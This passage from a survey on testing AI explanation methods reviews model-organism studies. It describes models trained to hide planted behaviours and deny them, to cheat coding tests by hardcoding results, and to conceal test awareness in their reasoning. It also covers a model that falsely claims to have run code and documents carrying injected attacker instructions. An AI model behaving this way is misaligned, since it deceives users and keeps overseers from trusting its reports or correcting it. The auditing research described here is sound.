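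In the study of readers, people rated how likely they were to recommend a flawed model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, the median was 4 for people who saw no explanation and 3 for those who saw one, whatever its type, so explanations made people a little more doubtful but not enough to reject the model. With a warning, the median fell to 2 only for a method that tests concepts chosen by the user.

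*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explainers on shortcuts the user doesn't know about, and finds that some explainers may be effective. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as detection, since an explanation can contain a trace of the shortcut that a person wouldn't notice.

### Secrets and habits planted in language models

Researchers can also train a language model to have a secret or a habit and then see whether an explainer finds it. They call this kind of model a "model organism", after the animals biologists study in place of people.

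*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of numbers as the planted cause. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character gave five attributes random weights between −100 and 100, and the training data showed the choices but not the weights. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't infer them from common sense about ceilings or square footage.

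The researchers first used the models' new choices to estimate the weights they had learned. These estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 and 0.87. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models. After the models were trained on the correct weights for half the characters, the correlations for the other half were 0.74 and 0.75.

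Secret words provide a similar test for verbalizers. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied Anthropic's released verbalizers to models trained to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without saying it. When the three models read identical text, the descriptions named the model's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Restating the input can't explain that difference, which answers one of the main objections to these tools, at least for secret words.

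*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tested 20 secret words and found that the verbalizer often wrote "book", and less often "song", whatever the secret was. The comparison between models matters because a test of only the model with the secret "book" would have given an excellent result.

The same study trained verbalizers with a bonus for naming the secret word. It used six words for training, seven for choosing settings and seven for the final test. On the test words, the share of descriptions that named the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for a Qwen model, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for a Gemma model. The verbalizers had received no reward for the test words, so the gain for Qwen didn't come from memorising the answers.

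Habits are harder to score than words. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a quiet preference for Russia's interests. Further training had taught the models not to confess. An AI investigator could question each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. One correct guess counted as success, which is generous.

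The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool, in which another model wrote varied text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the model's internal state helped on some models and made things worse on others. For a model sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle.

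The investigator didn't always reach the right conclusion from useful evidence. Some models cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results. For these models, the sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Scoring only the tool's output would not have revealed this failure.

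### A separate answer for each case

A secret word stays the same in every conversation, so an explainer could learn it once and repeat it. To check an explanation of one decision, researchers need to know what caused that decision. The hints inserted for Phi-CCT provide this knowledge, but only for causes that appear in the text.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to provide a known answer for an internal state. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign, §, in its answer whenever it recognised that it was being tested, and not to mention this in its written reasoning. They then used the sign to label each conversation.

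They measured how well three kinds of tool could predict the sign from the model's earlier internal states. The score is the chance that a tool ranks a random conversation with the sign above a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The best median scores were 0.661 for simple probes, 0.717 for the Jacobian lens, which translates a state into likely words, and 0.632 for activation oracles. These scores overstate how well the tools work because they are the best of many variants, and none of the tools is reliable.

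A tool can do very well on such a test by detecting only the wording of the prompts. In one set of questions, the prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicted the sign with a score of 0.973.

The label has problems too. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to one set of multiple-choice questions but only 5.0% of answers to a well-known set of harmful requests. It almost disappeared when the instructions said that the conversation wasn't a test, so it responds to the idea of testing. Without such instructions, though, it mostly tracks whether a question looks like an exam. The tools may have done badly partly because they targeted something broader than the label captures.

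### Facts about the world

Checking an explanation's claims against verified facts catches errors that planted causes don't cover. If an explanation states that the borrower has missed two payments, the lender can check the file. A clinician can check the steps in a medical answer, as in the study by Jiang and colleagues. But the claims in an explanation can all be true without having influenced the model.

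*FaithLM* (2024) compares its explanations with reference explanations and separately measures their fidelity to the model. It uses "fidelity" for a counterfactual test, not for the share of matching outputs. In its example, a model is asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer, and it answers "no" because similar poles repel. When the researchers add to the question the claim that similar poles attract, the model switches to "yes", which counts as evidence that the original explanation was faithful.

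This is weak evidence because a model that follows instructions may accept almost any relevant premise, whether or not it used the corresponding fact the first time. *FaithLM* also rewrites its explanations to raise this score, so the improved score is no longer an independent check. Agreement with the reference explanations also improved, which is more useful evidence, but that comparison concerns magnets and not the model.

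The input can provide a verified fact to test against. Torrielli and colleagues used documents with an attacker's instructions inserted at a known place. Descriptions of the model's state mentioned the attack 13 to 66 times more often inside the inserted text than outside it. This shows that the descriptions follow what the model is reading, but not whether the model was about to obey the instructions.

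### What annotators expect

Human annotations are the easiest reference to misread. Agreement with them supports only an explanation's plausibility, as with the highlighted beer reviews. Zhou and colleagues similarly criticize a method promoted for its cleaner-looking maps, since it isn't clear that a faithful map should look clean.

Disagreement with annotators is more informative, but it has two possible causes. If a map highlights the corner of an X-ray, the explainer may be wrong, or the model may be using the corner, and the annotations don't show which.

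### How a score of 78% can mislead

Suppose the lender has tested an explainer on cases with known causes. The explainer names the feature the model used in 90% of cases where the model is right and 30% of cases where it is wrong, and the model is right 80% of the time. The overall score is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%

Among 1,000 borrowers, the explainer identifies the real cause of 720 of the 800 correct predictions but only 60 of the 200 wrong ones, so 140 borrowers get both a wrong prediction and a wrong reason for it. An explainer that was right 78% of the time in both groups would have the same overall score, but only 44 borrowers would get both a wrong prediction and a wrong reason.

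The overall score can go up without any change in the explainer. If the lender's model improved to 95% accuracy, the score would rise to 87%, though the explainer would still miss the cause of seven in ten of the model's mistakes.

An explainer could easily produce a gap like this by ignoring the model and naming whatever feature usually makes sense for the prediction. This guess is often correct when the model is right, because the model has often used a sensible feature. But the guess misses the cause when the model is wrong because of something odd, such as nine open accounts.

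Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, split scores by group of people instead. In their example, explanations for male patients show that a model relies on the hospital's name, while those for female patients wrongly point to fever and heart rate, so doctors would learn to distrust the model only for men. For models with known weights, Dai and colleagues measured how many of an explanation's top features are among the model's most heavily weighted features. They found that differences between groups were more likely with complex models. The same calculation works for right and wrong predictions.

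Splitting the score requires enough mistakes. A test on 100 borrowers would include only about 20 mistakes, and if the explainer named the cause of six of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. It is better to collect extra mistakes for the test, then weight the two groups by their real frequency for any overall figure.

### A procedure for checking an explainer

A lender could put these pieces together as follows.

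1. Plant several different causes, each in its own copy of the model, and leave some copies without any. Keep the real evidence useful, so that a planted cause sometimes leads the model to a wrong answer. The coin-toss labels of Zhou and colleagues prove that a model uses the clue, but their near-perfect models leave few mistakes to explain.
2. Check that each cause took hold. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, filtered models from AuditBench by how clearly they showed their planted behaviour before testing seven of them. For each test case, remove the clue and record whether the prediction changes.
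3. Set some causes aside before building the explainer, and don't use them to train it, tune it or choose between versions. Holding out cases isn't enough if every case has the same cause, because the explainer can learn to name it every time.
4. Run the explainer on the held-out causes and on the copies without any. Compare it with a guesser that sees only the borrower's file and the prediction.
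5. Score truth about the model and truth about the world separately. "Default, because of nine open accounts" is right about the model if the accounts changed its prediction, and wrong about the world if the borrower repaid.
6. Report each score separately for right and wrong predictions, with the number of cases.

Dingeto's failed attempts to reward grounded claims suggest that developers need a new test once they start rewarding explainers for scoring high on this one.

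### From planted causes to natural ones

Deployed models don't have a deliberately planted reliance on the word "ship". The value of these tests therefore depends on whether an explainer that finds planted causes also finds the ones that arise by accident in ordinary training.

There is good evidence that many planted habits are unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models trained on narrow topics. Comparing their internal states with those of the original models revealed the training topic, even on unrelated text. The paper calls these traces artificially strong and recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible.

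Results also depend on how the experimenters train the behaviour into the model. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. It was 22.2% for the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Both types were trained to have the same 14 behaviours, though the strength of those behaviours may have varied.

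In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits, including a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models by seven methods. To control for the strength of the habit, they adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The success of activation oracles and other tools still varied widely. The tools often did worst when the researchers had worked the habit into the model's original training, which is closer to how natural habits arise. They also did much worse on most of the 96 models that had learned a habit by distillation.

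These models had only about a billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in larger ones. But it would be a mistake to quote a single success rate for an explainer without saying how the experimenters planted the cause. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities and make its writing unnatural, and that results from a damaged model may not carry over. It proposes checking for both problems as well as for the habit.

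Two studies also tested natural behaviour. Plunkett and colleagues found that training on planted preferences also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had planted. Kane and colleagues tested an auditing method that trains a small fraction of a model's weights on examples of a bad behaviour, on the theory that a model will learn the behaviour faster if it already has a hidden tendency towards it. The method worked on planted habits, and they then tried it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. A large automated search had found prompts that trigger this, but none that make the model lash out or recommend hard drugs.

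With 5% of the trainable weights, the model made false claims about code at 64% of the level that full training produced. The figure for the other two behaviours was 0%. This matches the search result, which is encouraging because nobody planted the habit. However, the search could have missed something, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

A counterfactual test more directly checks a natural cause that an explanation names. It doesn't depend on the model's training, but it can test only causes that somebody has thought to name.
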